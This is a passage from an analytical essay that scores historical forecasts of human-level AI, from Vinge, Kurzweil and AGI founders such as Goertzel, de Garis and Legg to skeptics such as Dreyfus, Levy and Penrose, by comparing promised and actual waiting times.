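*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts that Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, argued in 1983 that superhuman intelligence was inevitable even though the process that would produce it "cannot yet be predicted". In a 1993 paper for NASA, he predicted that the means to create it would exist within thirty years, based largely on the steady improvement of hardware. He knew that enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for about thirty years, so he also gave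 calendar dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. That is 2,000 times Moravec's 1988 figure, but if computing power grew a thousandfold every 20 years, it would take only 22 years to make up the difference. Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to reach this level around 2020 and a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029.

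The first of these dates was wrong by a wide margin. A $699 graphics card of 2020 performed about 3 × 10¹³ ordinary arithmetic operations per second, several hundred times fewer than the forecast required. The second forecast may still come true. Language models have already fooled judges in short conversations, but Kurzweil's bet with Mitch Kapor requires two-hour interviews and runs until the end of 2029.

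| Claim | Date implied | If AGI arrived in 2026 | If it has not arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988: brain-level hardware for $10 million | Before 2010 | Right | Right |
| Moravec, 1988: robots with human intelligence are common | 2038 | Open | Open |
| Moravec, 1998: brain-level hardware in cheap machines | 2020s | Roughly right | Roughly right |
| Vinge, 1993: the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years | 2023 | Early, ratio 0.91 at most | Early, ratio below 0.91 |
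| Vinge, 1993: not before 2005, and not after 2030 | 2005 to 2030 | Open, or right if AGI is enough | Open |
| Kurzweil, 1999: a machine passes the Turing test | 2029 | Right on a lenient test, otherwise open | Right on a lenient test, otherwise open |

Kurzweil's later forecast that human and artificial intelligence would merge in a "Singularity" in the mid-2040s also cannot be scored yet. Waltz's forecast rests on the same kind of extrapolation as Moravec's, so it adds little independent support for the method.

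### Ten-year plans and thirty-year curves

The hardware forecasters mostly did better than the programmes. ICOT and Cyc were each planned to take about ten years, but the goals that required intelligence took 1.5 to 4 times as long or remain unmet. Vinge's forecast of thirty years was at worst slightly too short if AGI arrived in 2026, and Moravec's fifty years have not yet passed. ICOT's planners considered ten years a relatively long period and chose it because some of the goals were risky.

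The two groups made different kinds of claim, however. ICOT and Lenat each had to make a named method work, while Vinge could be wrong about the method and still get the date right. His later date also gave him more time before anyone could prove him wrong. Extrapolating a curve can also produce an accurate date from poor reasoning. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams used the rate at which coal production doubled to calculate, in the 1900s, that the progress of thought would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. If AGI arrived in 2026, Adams was at most a few years out, even though he made his forecast more than three decades before anyone built an electronic computer.

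By 2003, a computer within Moravec's $10 million price had reached his first estimate of the brain's computing power. Even if the arrival of ChatGPT is counted as AGI, which is the most generous date, machines took almost 20 more years to show general intelligence. Forecasters still use more elaborate versions of the method. Sarma and colleagues report that in early 2026, the central estimates for AGI from models based on computing power were in the 2030s. Those dates would leave little time for intelligent robots to become common by 2038.

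## Scoring the companies and laboratories that set out to build AGI, 1995 to 2019

Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil forecast general AI but did not set out to build it. From the mid-1990s, a few people set up companies, institutes and research groups to build it, or something they regarded as a large step towards it, and some of them named a year. Their promises appeared in press releases, fundraising pages, seminar notices and mailing lists, where collectors of published forecasts rarely look. This section scores only dated claims whose original source can be traced, so it omits Peter Voss, Numenta and Vicarious, who also worked on general or brain-like AI in these years.

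### Webmind's engine for mid-2002

In early 1998 Ben Goertzel and five co-founders got a few months' seed money from one founder's family for a company that would create and sell the first truly intelligent computer program. The company, first called Intelligenesis and then Webmind, grew to 130 people, about 60 of them in Brazil. At its peak, 45 of them worked on AI. By April 2001 it had run out of money. Webmind announced that bankruptcy was extremely likely, and said in the same release that its AI Engine had been due in mid-2002 and would "display true human-level intelligence" when complete.

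*Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (Goertzel, 2001) is an unusually frank history of Webmind, written a week after the company closed. Goertzel thought of a mind as a population of small agents that recognise patterns in one another and create new agents. His first program based on this theory, in 1994, ran out of memory and did little else. Webmind's version spread the agents over many machines. Some agents found loose associations between ideas, which guided other agents that reasoned. A process modelled on natural selection formed new concepts, which the reasoning agents evaluated.

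Goertzel thought more than once that the team was almost finished. In 1999 the parts began to work together and real intelligence seemed close, but the code could not handle the growing complexity, so the team rewrote the core from scratch. By the end of 2000 they had rewritten nearly everything and were ready to start teaching the system. Version 0.5, completed early in 2001, was the first to run all the parts together, but it was hundreds of times too slow to teach. It also had hundreds of interacting settings, and at that speed nobody could run the experiments needed to find good values for them.

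Goertzel still called the engine three-quarters finished, and compared his team to engineers who had built the world's first rocket and only had to add the nosecone. But nobody had ever finished a thinking machine, so he had no completed example to measure against. He could measure only how much of his own design existed, and that design might have been wrong. His confidence spread to at least one of his engineers, who went home to Bulgaria to build a thinking machine alone and expected it to take three months.

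The company had scheduled human-level intelligence without attaching any conditions. Counted from April 2001, the promised wait was about one year. If AGI arrived in 2026, the actual wait was 25 years, and the ratio of promised to actual wait is 0.04. If the schedule dated from the start of development in 1998, the ratio is 4 ÷ 28 = 0.14. Goertzel had good reason to blame the closure on a collapsing market and an investor who pulled out at the last minute, but the engine was already in serious trouble with little more than a year left on the schedule.

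### Promises with an "if" in them

Some of the staff regrouped as a nonprofit, the Real AI Institute, and started again with leaner code. In mid-2001 the institute said it believed it could launch "a baby digital mind" on its website by the end of March 2002. It said the only obstacle was covering the team's living expenses, and asked for $500,000 by the end of August to support two scientists and twelve engineers in Brazil for a year.

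Goertzel's next system was Novamente. In a talk printed in early 2007, Goertzel (2007) suggested that computer science could quite possibly produce powerful AGI by 2020, given a concerted effort to fund the field. He said Novamente might get there in five years "if we got enough funding and everything went right". He expected copying the human brain, the other route, to take until around 2040. Novamente had been a spare-time project since 2001 and had only just gained three full-time staff. It controlled a figure in a simulated world, where its teachers played fetch with it and tested whether it remembered that a hidden object still existed. Goertzel estimated that Novamente was perhaps 40% built, which by his own measure left him further from finishing than he had been six years earlier, when Webmind was three-quarters built.

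Someone who promises AGI in five years if funded has predicted nothing about a world in which the funding never comes. But if every such claim escapes judgement, founders can protect themselves from failure by adding one word. Four rules are reasonably fair to both sides:

1. If the speaker named a condition that other people can check, and the condition failed, the claim is void. It is neither a hit nor a miss.
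2. If the condition came true later, the promised wait starts then.
3. If the condition is too vague to check, work out a ratio but keep it out of any average.
4. An assumption that the speaker never stated excuses nothing. Every schedule assumes that the company will survive, including Webmind's.

People also tend to drop the conditions when they repeat a claim. Suppose a founder gives an 80% chance of AGI within five years if the company gets funding and no chance if it doesn't, but privately thinks the chance of funding is 25%. The founder's overall probability is 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%, but a listener will probably remember "five years".

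The first rule voids the promise of a baby mind, because the promise had a precise condition and Goertzel's later description of his spare-time work strongly suggests that the money for a full-time team never came. The five-year promise for Novamente falls under the third rule, because Goertzel did not say how much funding was enough and the condition that "everything went right" could excuse almost any failure. Its ratio would be 5 ÷ 19 = 0.26.

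Goertzel's date of 2020 shows how much a score under the second rule depends on the starting date. He asked for a concerted effort to fund the field, and the field got one, though most of the money went to other people. Measured from 2007, he allowed 13 years for something that took 19 if AGI arrived in 2026, a ratio of 0.68. But someone could argue that serious funding began when Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Thirteen years from then is 2027, which would make the same forecast almost exactly right. Whoever applies the second rule should therefore choose the starting date before calculating the score.

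Goertzel did not always apply his own condition. In 2006 he gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", with the caveat that it would take ten years if people really tried. At a conference three years later, he said he had just seven years left, according to a report from the conference in The New Atlantis (2009). If nobody had really tried in the meantime, he should still have had ten. By counting down, perhaps as a joke, he kept the deadline at 2016, and that year passed without a Singularity. In 2011 he was applying OpenCog, an open-source successor to Novamente, to game characters in virtual worlds, according to *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source* (Dambrot, 2011).

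Webmind is the nearest thing to a test of whether the money would have made the difference. It gave Goertzel three years and far more people than the fifteen or so he later asked for, but the machine at the end was too slow to teach. He argued that those years had shown him what to build, so the next attempt would be much quicker. A single failed attempt can't refute that, but it doesn't support a five-year estimate either.

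### De Garis's billion neurons

Hugo de Garis led the Brain Builder Group at ATR, a research laboratory near Kyoto. He promised that his eight-year project, CAM-Brain, would end in 2001 with an artificial brain of a billion neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain.

*CAM-Brain* (de Garis, 1996) described how to grow a neural network inside a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that each change state according to their neighbours' states. A sequence of signals runs along a trail of cells, and each signal makes the tip of the trail extend, turn or branch. Where two trails collide, they can form a synapse. A genetic algorithm keeps the sequences that grow into the best networks, then mutates and recombines them. De Garis had earlier evolved small networks to control a simulated four-legged creature called Lizzy, and virtually every network he tried to evolve had worked. He planned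 to evolve thousands of modules and assemble them into a brain.

De Garis needed a faster machine. By his figures, growing and testing one network in a block of a million cells takes about 500 steps, or 500 million cell updates, and a search with 100 candidates over 100 generations needs 10,000 such tests. The best available machine, MIT's CAM-8, updated 200 million cells a second, so it would have taken about seven hours to evolve each module and eight years to evolve 10,000 of them. A machine that updated 100 billion cells a second would need less than a minute for each module and about six days for all 10,000. De Garis thought such a machine was at most a few years away. He was roughly right, since by 2000 he had one that evolved a module in seconds.

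Speed was only part of the problem, because somebody also had to decide what each module should do. A 1997 seminar notice from the Krasnow Institute, *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, described modules of about 100 neurons each, so a billion neurons required ten million modules. De Garis expected a small group to build a brain of that size by 2001. Yet in the same notice he hoped that Japan would fund a separate project, also of ten million modules, that would employ 2,000 engineers from 2000 to 2005.

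The project's interim goals slipped first. De Garis's group planned to finish building a robot kitten, Robokoneko, by the end of 1997. That December, the writer Damien Broderick checked the project's web page and reported in *the latest on de Garis's CAM brains* (1997) that the kitten had moved to April 1999, though the billion neurons were still due in 2001. The planned brain then shrank to 40 million neurons, the figure de Garis gave for the kitten when he visited a US government laboratory, according to Berkeley Lab's *Robot To Demonstrate Evolvable Neural Network Hardware*. *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains* (De Garis, Korkin and Shimohara, 2000) still gave that figure in April 2000, which was 4% of the billion-neuron target with about a year left.

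The finished machine had 74.5 million neurons, and the 2001 *Guinness Book of World Records* listed it as the most complex artificial brain. In the demonstration that a journalist saw for *Genobyte's brain thinks for itself*, the kitten walked only as a simulation on a laptop screen.

De Garis blamed other people for the end of the project in an account that Broderick (2002) forwarded to a mailing list as *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*. By his account, Starlab, a Brussels laboratory, bought one of the machines for half a million dollars, and switching it on often cut the power to the building. It worked well after a move, but the head of Starlab did not pay the full price, and the engineer who had built the machine then turned it off over the internet. Starlab went bankrupt in 2001, and de Garis had seen his machine run for about a month. He thought that brain building could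 have succeeded in 2001 or 2002 and would now take a few years longer. But even in full working order, the machine had only about 7% of the neurons he had promised.

IBM researchers simulated more than a billion neurons on a supercomputer in 2009. If only size counts, the wait from de Garis's 1996 paper was 13 years instead of the predicted five, so the ratio of predicted to actual time is 0.38. That ratio is generous, because he had promised evolved circuits that did useful things. He later tried the method again in China with a more modest aim. *The China-Brain Project* (de Garis, Shi and colleagues, 2009) described a plan for 10,000 to 50,000 modules to control a robot by 2011, and did not mention a billion neurons. De Garis retired in late 2010.

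None of this was a forecast of AGI for 2001, though a collector could easily record it as one. When an author gave a date only for a partial AI, Armstrong used it as the author's date for AI, so if he had found only the 1996 paper, he would have entered de Garis under 2001. But *Hugo de Garis*, a profile on Goertzel's website, reports that he said around 2001 that real AI was "still many decades away", because nobody knew how the brain stored a memory or what an idea was. He thought people would first have to scan the brain and analyse the results. If AGI arrived in 2026, about 25 years later and without any such scan, he expected his own machine far too early and AGI too late.

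### Markram's human brain

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, wanted to copy a brain in biological detail. In July 2009 he told a TED conference that it was possible to build a human brain within ten years, and that if his team succeeded, they would send a hologram to speak there. He is a borderline insider because his main purpose was to understand the brain and its diseases, and his claim concerns a step towards AGI. Dambrot, who interviewed Goertzel two years later, described the goal of Markram's Blue Brain Project as a human neocortex in roughly eight years, which also gives a deadline of about 2019. Dambrot wrongly credited Blue Brain with IBM's simulation of a cat's cortex, so the rest of that description is less useful than the date.

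Markram's team missed the deadline. Blue Brain closed in December 2024, and by then its aim was a digital reconstruction of the mouse brain. Fifteen years had passed since the 10-year forecast, so the ratio of predicted to actual wait is below 10 ÷ 15, or 0.67.

Lack of money is a poor excuse in this case. In 2013 the European Union began funding Markram's Human Brain Project, with a budget of €1 billion over ten years. If the ten years are counted from then, as the second rule for conditional claims would allow, they ended in 2023 without a working human brain.

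### The Singularity Institute's deadline

In *Sites* (1996), Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 17, told a mailing list about his essay "Staring into the Singularity". By "Singularity" he meant the creation of an intelligence greater than the human one. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* records his forecast as 2021, which he reached by extrapolating hardware progress and assuming that better computers would help to design their successors. He may have made the forecast after 1996, because a reader who commented on *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications* could find no copy older than 2000. The difference hardly affects the score. If AGI arrives in 2026 at the earliest, the ratio of predicted to actual wait is at most 0.83 for a claim made in 1996 and 0.81 for one made in 2000. Yudkowsky had no project of his own in 1996, so this was an outsider's forecast.

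Yudkowsky became an insider in July 2000, when he helped create the Singularity Institute. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) had already proposed that such an institute develop a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a human but able to redesign itself, then use its improved intelligence to do so again. At first he wanted thousands of volunteers to write the core as open-source software. Businesses would use early versions to find errors in their own programs, and an industry would grow around the software. The institute would begin with one or two full-time developers. After it opened, he decided that a small private team might be enough.

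Yudkowsky set 2010 as the target date and said 2005 would be better. He added that this was "not the most likely date". The target reflected his estimate of how long people had before nanotechnology, the engineering of matter atom by atom, gave them weapons that could wipe out humanity. He wrote that the project couldn't count on finishing by 2005 or on having until 2020. The institute missed its target, but the target was a deadline, so it would be a mistake to record "AGI by 2010" as his forecast.

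Yudkowsky set the deadline because he guessed that nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010, and that forecast failed. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, which reproduces his early passage making this guess, argues that a dramatic and confident belief about technology guided each stage of his career, and that the older beliefs turned out to be wrong. This criticism fits the nanotechnology guess better than the AI dates in the plan, which he had hedged.

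Yudkowsky was less careful a year or so later. In January 2001 another member of a mailing list asked what he was relying on for "the 2008 runaway". He replied that he had once pictured the Singularity as a distant day when the whole human race would network its computers to build the AI, but had now "figured out how to build the darn thing myself" on a cluster of ordinary computers. A reader promptly asked where the development plans and the funding were.

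Yudkowsky later recalled that his real guess in those years had been about 2008 to 2015, and that he had widened it to 2005 to 2020 to allow for error. Some writers have quoted him as predicting 2005, which is only the start of the wider range. If the forecast is dated to 2000 and AGI arrived in 2026, the ratio is 20 ÷ 26 = 0.77 for the end of the wider range and about 0.48 for its middle. Both are upper bounds, because he meant something smarter than people, a higher bar than AGI. The wider range was supposed to cover almost every likely date, so missing it altogether counts against his confidence as well as his central guess.

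Between 1998 and 2002, Yudkowsky produced design documents and volunteers started a programming language called Flare, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. No seed AI followed. Yudkowsky has asked people to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. That is a good reason not to treat the dates he gave then as his current opinion, but they remain part of the record.

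### DeepMind and OpenAI

In 2011, a year after co-founding DeepMind in London, Shane Legg answered Alexander Kruel's questions about when machines would reach roughly human level if no global catastrophe stopped progress. Legg gave a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050.

At the end of that year he wrote on his blog that he was once again leaving his prediction unchanged. He described it as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates, with a mean of 2028 and a peak, the single most likely year, of 2025. The median of such a curve lies between its peak and its mean, so his median date in this version was slightly earlier than 2028.

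As of December 2026, Legg's forecast is open unless AGI has already arrived. If AGI arrived this year, he expected a wait of 17 years and it took 15, a ratio of 1.13, which would make his forecast the closest of all the dated AGI forecasts by founders in this period. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2028, the forecast still won't have failed outright, because Legg gave later dates a probability of one half.

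If Legg's prediction proves accurate, it will be weaker evidence of special insight than it seems. The median date in the main dataset falls between 2030 and 2037, depending on the method, so his date was only a little earlier than a typical guess. Kruel also put his questions to many people, so at least one of them was likely to give a date close to the right one.

DeepMind had far more money than the earlier companies. Google bought it in 2014 for a reported £400 million, and two years later DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. The success was limited to Go, but DeepMind had progressed beyond unfinished, pre-release software.

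OpenAI's announcement of December 2015 contains no timeline claim to score, because it gave no date for human-level AI. The founders wrote that AI's surprising history made it hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach. They wanted a leading research institution to exist when it did. Their backers committed $1 billion, most of which the founders did not expect to spend for years.

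Over the next four years, OpenAI's leaders made bolder claims about AGI but were no more precise about when it would arrive. OpenAI's charter of April 2018 committed the company to trying to build AGI and called the timeline uncertain. It also promised that OpenAI would stop competing with a careful rival that came close to AGI first, for example one with a better-than-even chance of success within two years. That November, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in a talk that people should take near-term AGI seriously as a possibility. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion, which OpenAI expected to spend within five years, possibly much faster. This was a forecast of spending, not of AGI, and Sam Altman said even this sum might not be enough to reach AGI.

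Sutskever's 2018 warning called near-term AGI only a possibility, so it would look sensible if AGI arrived in 2026 and he could still defend it if AGI took another thirty years. By not naming a year, OpenAI avoided Webmind's mistake, but it also left outsiders with no way to check its leaders' judgement of timing.

A founder can be right about the direction of a technology without knowing its timetable. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) recalls going to a conference in 2015, a few months before OpenAI began, and worrying that talented people were wasting their effort on a technology that did not exist. He wrote an article about it and now says he was plainly wrong. He trusts the early believers much more as a result, though he acknowledges that the Extropians, an earlier circle of technological optimists, got a good deal badly wrong. The people he praises bet their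 careers on AI becoming important and improving quickly, as Goertzel and Yudkowsky had done fifteen years before. By Matthews's standard, Goertzel and Yudkowsky were right too, even though their predicted dates were wrong.

### The scores

As before, the ratios for AGI assume that it arrived in 2026 and are otherwise upper bounds.

| Claim | Date implied | What came of it | Wait ratio or verdict |
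|---|---|---|---|
| Webmind, 2001: engine with human-level intelligence | Mid-2002 | An unfinished engine, too slow to teach | 0.04 to 0.14 |
| Real AI Institute, 2001: a baby mind, given $500,000 | March 2002 | No full-time team | Void |
| Goertzel, 2006: a positive Singularity, if people really tried | 2016 | None by 2016 | 0.50, vague condition |
| Goertzel, 2007: AGI through Novamente, if funded and all went right | 2012 | Simple play in a simulated world | 0.26, vague condition |
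| Goertzel, 2007: AGI through computer science, given concerted funding | 2020 | Funding came, mostly to others | 0.68, or about 1 with a later start |
| De Garis, 1996: a brain of a billion neurons | 2001 | 74.5 million neurons | 0.38 on size alone |
| De Garis, about 2001: real AI is many decades away | 2030s at the earliest | AGI, 2026, if it has arrived | Late error, or open |
| Markram, 2009: a human brain | 2019 | Work on a mouse brain | Below 0.67 |
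| Yudkowsky, 1999: target for a seed AI | 2010 | Design documents | Missed as a plan, never a forecast |
| Yudkowsky, about 2000, as recalled later: the Singularity | 2005 to 2020 | None by 2020 | 0.77 at most |
| Legg, 2011: even chance of human-level AI | 2028 | DeepMind still at work | 1.13, or open |
| OpenAI, 2015 to 2019: AGI, no year given | None | OpenAI still at work | Nothing to score |

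Goertzel's guess of about 2040 for AGI built by copying the brain is also still open. Every other AGI date in the table has passed, except Legg's and de Garis's unspecific "many decades".

Most of the failed dates were one to thirteen years away when the founders gave them, and most were for a machine the speaker was building or wanted money to build. Legg was forecasting when anyone would succeed. His even-odds date was 17 years away, and his 10% and 90% dates were 32 years apart. OpenAI's leaders gave no date. Webmind, CAM-Brain and the seed AI project stopped before any of them had a system that worked as planned, while DeepMind and OpenAI stayed in business and kept producing systems that did new things.

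The comparison is based on very little evidence, because the more successful group made only one dated forecast of AGI. That group was also chosen in hindsight. In 2011 DeepMind was a year old and one of its founders was a former colleague of Goertzel's, and a cautious observer would probably have put it on the same list as Webmind.

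## Scoring the skeptics

Insiders mostly went wrong by naming a year that was too early. Skeptics named years less often, and many combined three claims: that existing methods would fail, that AGI was at least a certain number of years away, and that no machine could ever achieve it. A skeptic can be right about the methods and wrong about the rest, so each claim needs a separate score.

A diagnosis counts as right if the criticized method never reached the goal, even if another method did. A date gets a wait ratio, as it did for insiders. But if a denial such as "not before 2050" fails, its ratio is only a minimum. A claim of impossibility can be refuted, but waiting can't prove it, so its best possible verdict is "not refuted".

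### The box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was one of the first people to work full-time on machine translation. By 1960 he had concluded that fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable, "not only in the near future but altogether". Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, quoted his argument at length. In Bar-Hillel's example, a child called John finds the toy box he was looking for, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or a playpen. Readers choose the playpen at once because they know roughly how big pens, toy boxes and playpens are, which is knowledge that a dictionary and a grammar do not contain. Bar-Hillel thought it absurd to suggest giving the computer a universal encyclopedia, since the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite.

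In 1960, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that no program could reliably translate "The box was in the pen", because it would need an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge to tell that "pen" meant a playpen. Programs built from dictionaries and grammar rules never did produce high-quality translations, but he was wrong that no other method could. Language models now choose the right meaning, having learned the sizes of things from ordinary text without anyone writing the encyclopedia. Since he predicted "never", his error can't be expressed as a ratio between the predicted and actual waits.

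Bar-Hillel also made a narrower claim that has held up much better. He did not believe that machines would ever translate consistently well unless their programs let them learn, in a sophisticated sense of the word, and the machines that eventually did so were learning machines.

His one dated forecast erred in the other direction. In 1959 he passed on what he considered the best current estimate, that a reliable machine for reading varied print was five years away. In 1976, 17 years later, Ray Kurzweil's company brought out a machine that read most ordinary typefaces. The ratio of predicted to actual years is 5 ÷ 17 = 0.29, about as bad as the founders' forecasts.

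The librarian Mortimer Taube made a cruder version of the argument about translation in 1961. He held that translation needs intuition, because the words of two languages do not match one to one, and that computers cannot have intuition. Muehlhauser found little argument for the second claim. Taube also seemed to say that machines could not learn, though his own book admitted that some programs had learned to play checkers. Muehlhauser stopped reading the book after four chapters. Taube was right that word-for-word translation would not work, but wrong that computers could not translate or learn.

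### Dreyfus's argument

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, wrote his report for RAND after giving a talk there in August 1964. Muehlhauser calls it the most substantive critique of the early years. It goes like this:

1. **Research has stalled.** Work on games, problem solving and translation had followed the same curve, with quick success on easy cases and then very little. In 1960 the author of a geometry program wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963. They weren't. Pattern recognition had started late and stalled early, without any easy successes first.
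2. **People avoid the difficulties that stop programs.** A chess player notices an undefended rook without checking every piece, because cues at the edge of awareness draw attention to one part of the board. Someone solving a problem sees what is essential before starting. A listener makes an ambiguous phrase only as precise as the situation requires. "Stand near me" means one thing to a child in a crowd and another to a colleague at a test site.
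3. **These abilities are not fast, unconscious searches.** Researchers assumed that they were, but their evidence was poor. When Newell and Simon compared their General Problem Solver with a person thinking aloud, they found five discrepancies. A computer could in principle simulate the physics of the brain, but that would not show that the brain works in discrete steps, just as a chemical solution does not solve equations while it settles. In practice nobody knew the equations.
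4. **Computers need explicit data, and everyday life does not supply it.** Almost anything might affect a horse race, including whether a horse is allergic to goldenrod. A program that checked every such fact would never finish, and one that ignored most of them would sometimes ignore the one that mattered. A second program could pick out the relevant facts, but it would need a third to tell it what counts as relevant.
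5. **So intelligence is not a single scale that machines are climbing.** Programs can handle tasks with complete and simple rules, such as tic-tac-toe. They can't handle ordinary language or everyday situations. Chess and Go have complete rules but far too many positions, so programs would get only a little way with them.

Dreyfus concluded in the report that the boundary of what programs could do "is near", and that continued optimism bordered on self-delusion. Twenty pages earlier, he had written only that the boundary "may be near" and that experiments would have to show how far faster machines could push it back. He gave no year in either place.

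Dreyfus's diagnosis was very good. Muehlhauser had expected to side with Dreyfus's critics, but after reading the report he judged it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He also found that AI researchers had hardly answered it and had often misrepresented it when they did. Neural networks eventually mastered ordinary language, which programs made of explicit rules never did. They let many weak cues affect the result at once without listing them, which is closer to Dreyfus's account of human perception than to the programs he attacked.

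The claim of impossibility is harder to score, because it depends on what Dreyfus meant by "digital computer". Muehlhauser takes it as loose shorthand for a digital computer programmed with the symbolic methods of the time. Parts of the report support that reading, which makes Dreyfus right, but elsewhere he wrote that machines able to do everyday tasks could not be digital computers and would need the kind of flexibility that Shannon had described. The preface to *What Computers Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1972), the book that grew out of the report, quotes him as accepting that someone might build an artificial agent from parts sufficiently like a human's. He thought the question was philosophically interesting only if the builder had to use a digital computer. Neural networks run on digital computers, so his claim, taken literally, was wrong about language.

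He went wrong at the third step. He considered simulating human reasoning as explicit steps and simulating the brain's chemistry in full. He did not discuss very simplified networks of simulated nerve cells, though Frank Rosenblatt had been experimenting with them since the late 1950s.

Seymour Papert, who worked on AI at MIT, came close to saying this in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). His reply is very rude, but it separates Dreyfus's claim that AI had a limit in principle from his claims that the field had stagnated and that the limit was close. Papert objected that Dreyfus treated the failure of one algorithm as proof that no algorithm would work, and that he ignored the size of computers, never asking what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. Both objections were sound. Papert's claim that there was "no stagnation" was weaker,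 at least for language, where good results were still decades away.

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) used Dreyfus's criticism as one of five case studies and concluded that models are more reliable than expert judgement. Dreyfus had something like a model of why programs stalled, but he had no model of how quickly computers would improve, which he needed to make claims about the "near" future.

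### Chess, where both sides had to wait

Dreyfus's 1965 report states that a program by Newell, Shaw and Simon had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960, and that no program yet played even amateur chess. The claim about amateur chess may have been slightly out of date, since according to the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*, a program by MIT students could beat amateurs by 1962. Dreyfus is famous for a prediction that the report does not contain, that no computer could beat a ten-year-old at chess. *MacHack Attack*, a history on a chess website, repeats this story. In the version from CASTAC, a group of anthropologists who study technology, he believed that a computer could not beat even a child.

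In 1967 Dreyfus lost a chess game to Mac Hack VI, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. The result is poor evidence about the limits of computers, because Dreyfus was a weak player. He called himself a rank amateur in his book, as *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017) notes, and Greenblatt agreed. But the game did show that chess programs were still improving two years after Dreyfus had called them stagnant.

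Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997 is the more serious problem for Dreyfus. He was right about how people play. Even Newell, Shaw and Simon thought that a human considers well under 100 positions before a move. But he had assumed that a machine without human intuition couldn't cope with the number of possibilities, and Deep Blue was fast enough to do so, examining about 200 million positions a second. His own report contained a hint of this in a footnote, which observes that wherever anyone had compared the two, including in chess, programs without clever rules of thumb had done as well as programs with them, or better.

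David Levy made a claim that was much easier to score. In 1968 Levy, then the Scottish chess champion, bet John McCarthy and Donald Michie £500 that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. Papert later joined the bet against him. In 1978 Levy played the best program of the day, lost one game and won the match, and the Computer History Museum's *Endgame* records that he won the bet. The program Deep Thought beat him 4–0 in December 1989. The wait was 21 years, so the AI researchers who had bet on ten get a ratio of 0.48 (10/21).

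Levy was less reliable about the longer term. In 1973 he wrote that he would still win if the bet ran another ten years, to 1988, and he was right again, by a year. But he had seen so little progress in the underlying ideas that he also guessed no program would reach International Master level before 2000, and he called an electronic world champion science fiction. By 1989 programs had beaten grandmasters, who rank above International Masters. Levy had allowed at least 27 years for an advance that took at most 16, a ratio of at least 1.7. An electronic world champion followed in 1997. Knowing exactly what the programs of his day did badly was enough for Levy to win a ten-year bet, but it didn't let him forecast thirty years ahead.

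He was not unusual. According to the museum, a panel of experts in 1984, 13 years before a computer beat the best human player, could not agree on whether one ever would.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat everyone at chess was a long way off because it would need general intelligence. Such a program might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Garry Kasparov reasoned similarly in 1989. After beating one of Deep Blue's predecessors, he said that a machine able to beat the world champion could also write the best plays, and that this was impossible. Deep Blue beat him in 1997 without having general intelligence.

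Hofstadter and many of the founders wrongly assumed that great chess required general intelligence. The founders thought machines would soon master chess, so they predicted general intelligence too early, while Hofstadter thought general intelligence was far off and so predicted champion-level chess programs too late.

Hofstadter has since changed his mind about much more than chess. In a 2023 interview, he said he had once considered machines that rival human thought too distant to worry about. He said language models had shaken some of his deepest beliefs, and he now feared that they would soon eclipse humanity. He deserves some credit for publicly admitting that he changed his mind, which few people on either side have done.

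### Penrose and Gödel

The physicist Roger Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that mathematical insight is not a computation. He relied on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. For any consistent set of mathematical rules, F, that a computer could apply and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence, G, which in effect states that F cannot prove G. If F proved G, it would have proved something false. So if the rules of F are sound, G is true and F can't prove it. A mathematician who trusts F can see that G is true. Penrose concluded that the mathematician is not following F and, since the same argument applies to any other such set of rules, is not following rules of that kind.

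The usual reply is that the mathematician knows only that G is true *if* F is consistent, which a computer can also prove. To go further, a person would have to know that the rules describing their own reasoning were consistent, and nobody has written those rules down, let alone checked them. Muehlhauser's objection to Taube, who used the same theorem in 1961, also applies here. Human brains are intelligent without violating the theorem, so it is unclear why a machine couldn't be.

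Penrose's argument is not refuted as a claim about conscious understanding, since a machine might find proofs without understanding them. But anyone who took it to mean that computers would not do important original mathematics was wrong by September 2026, when OpenAI published its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. Because the claim about understanding is compatible with that proof, it is of very little use for predicting what machines will be able to do.

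### Go

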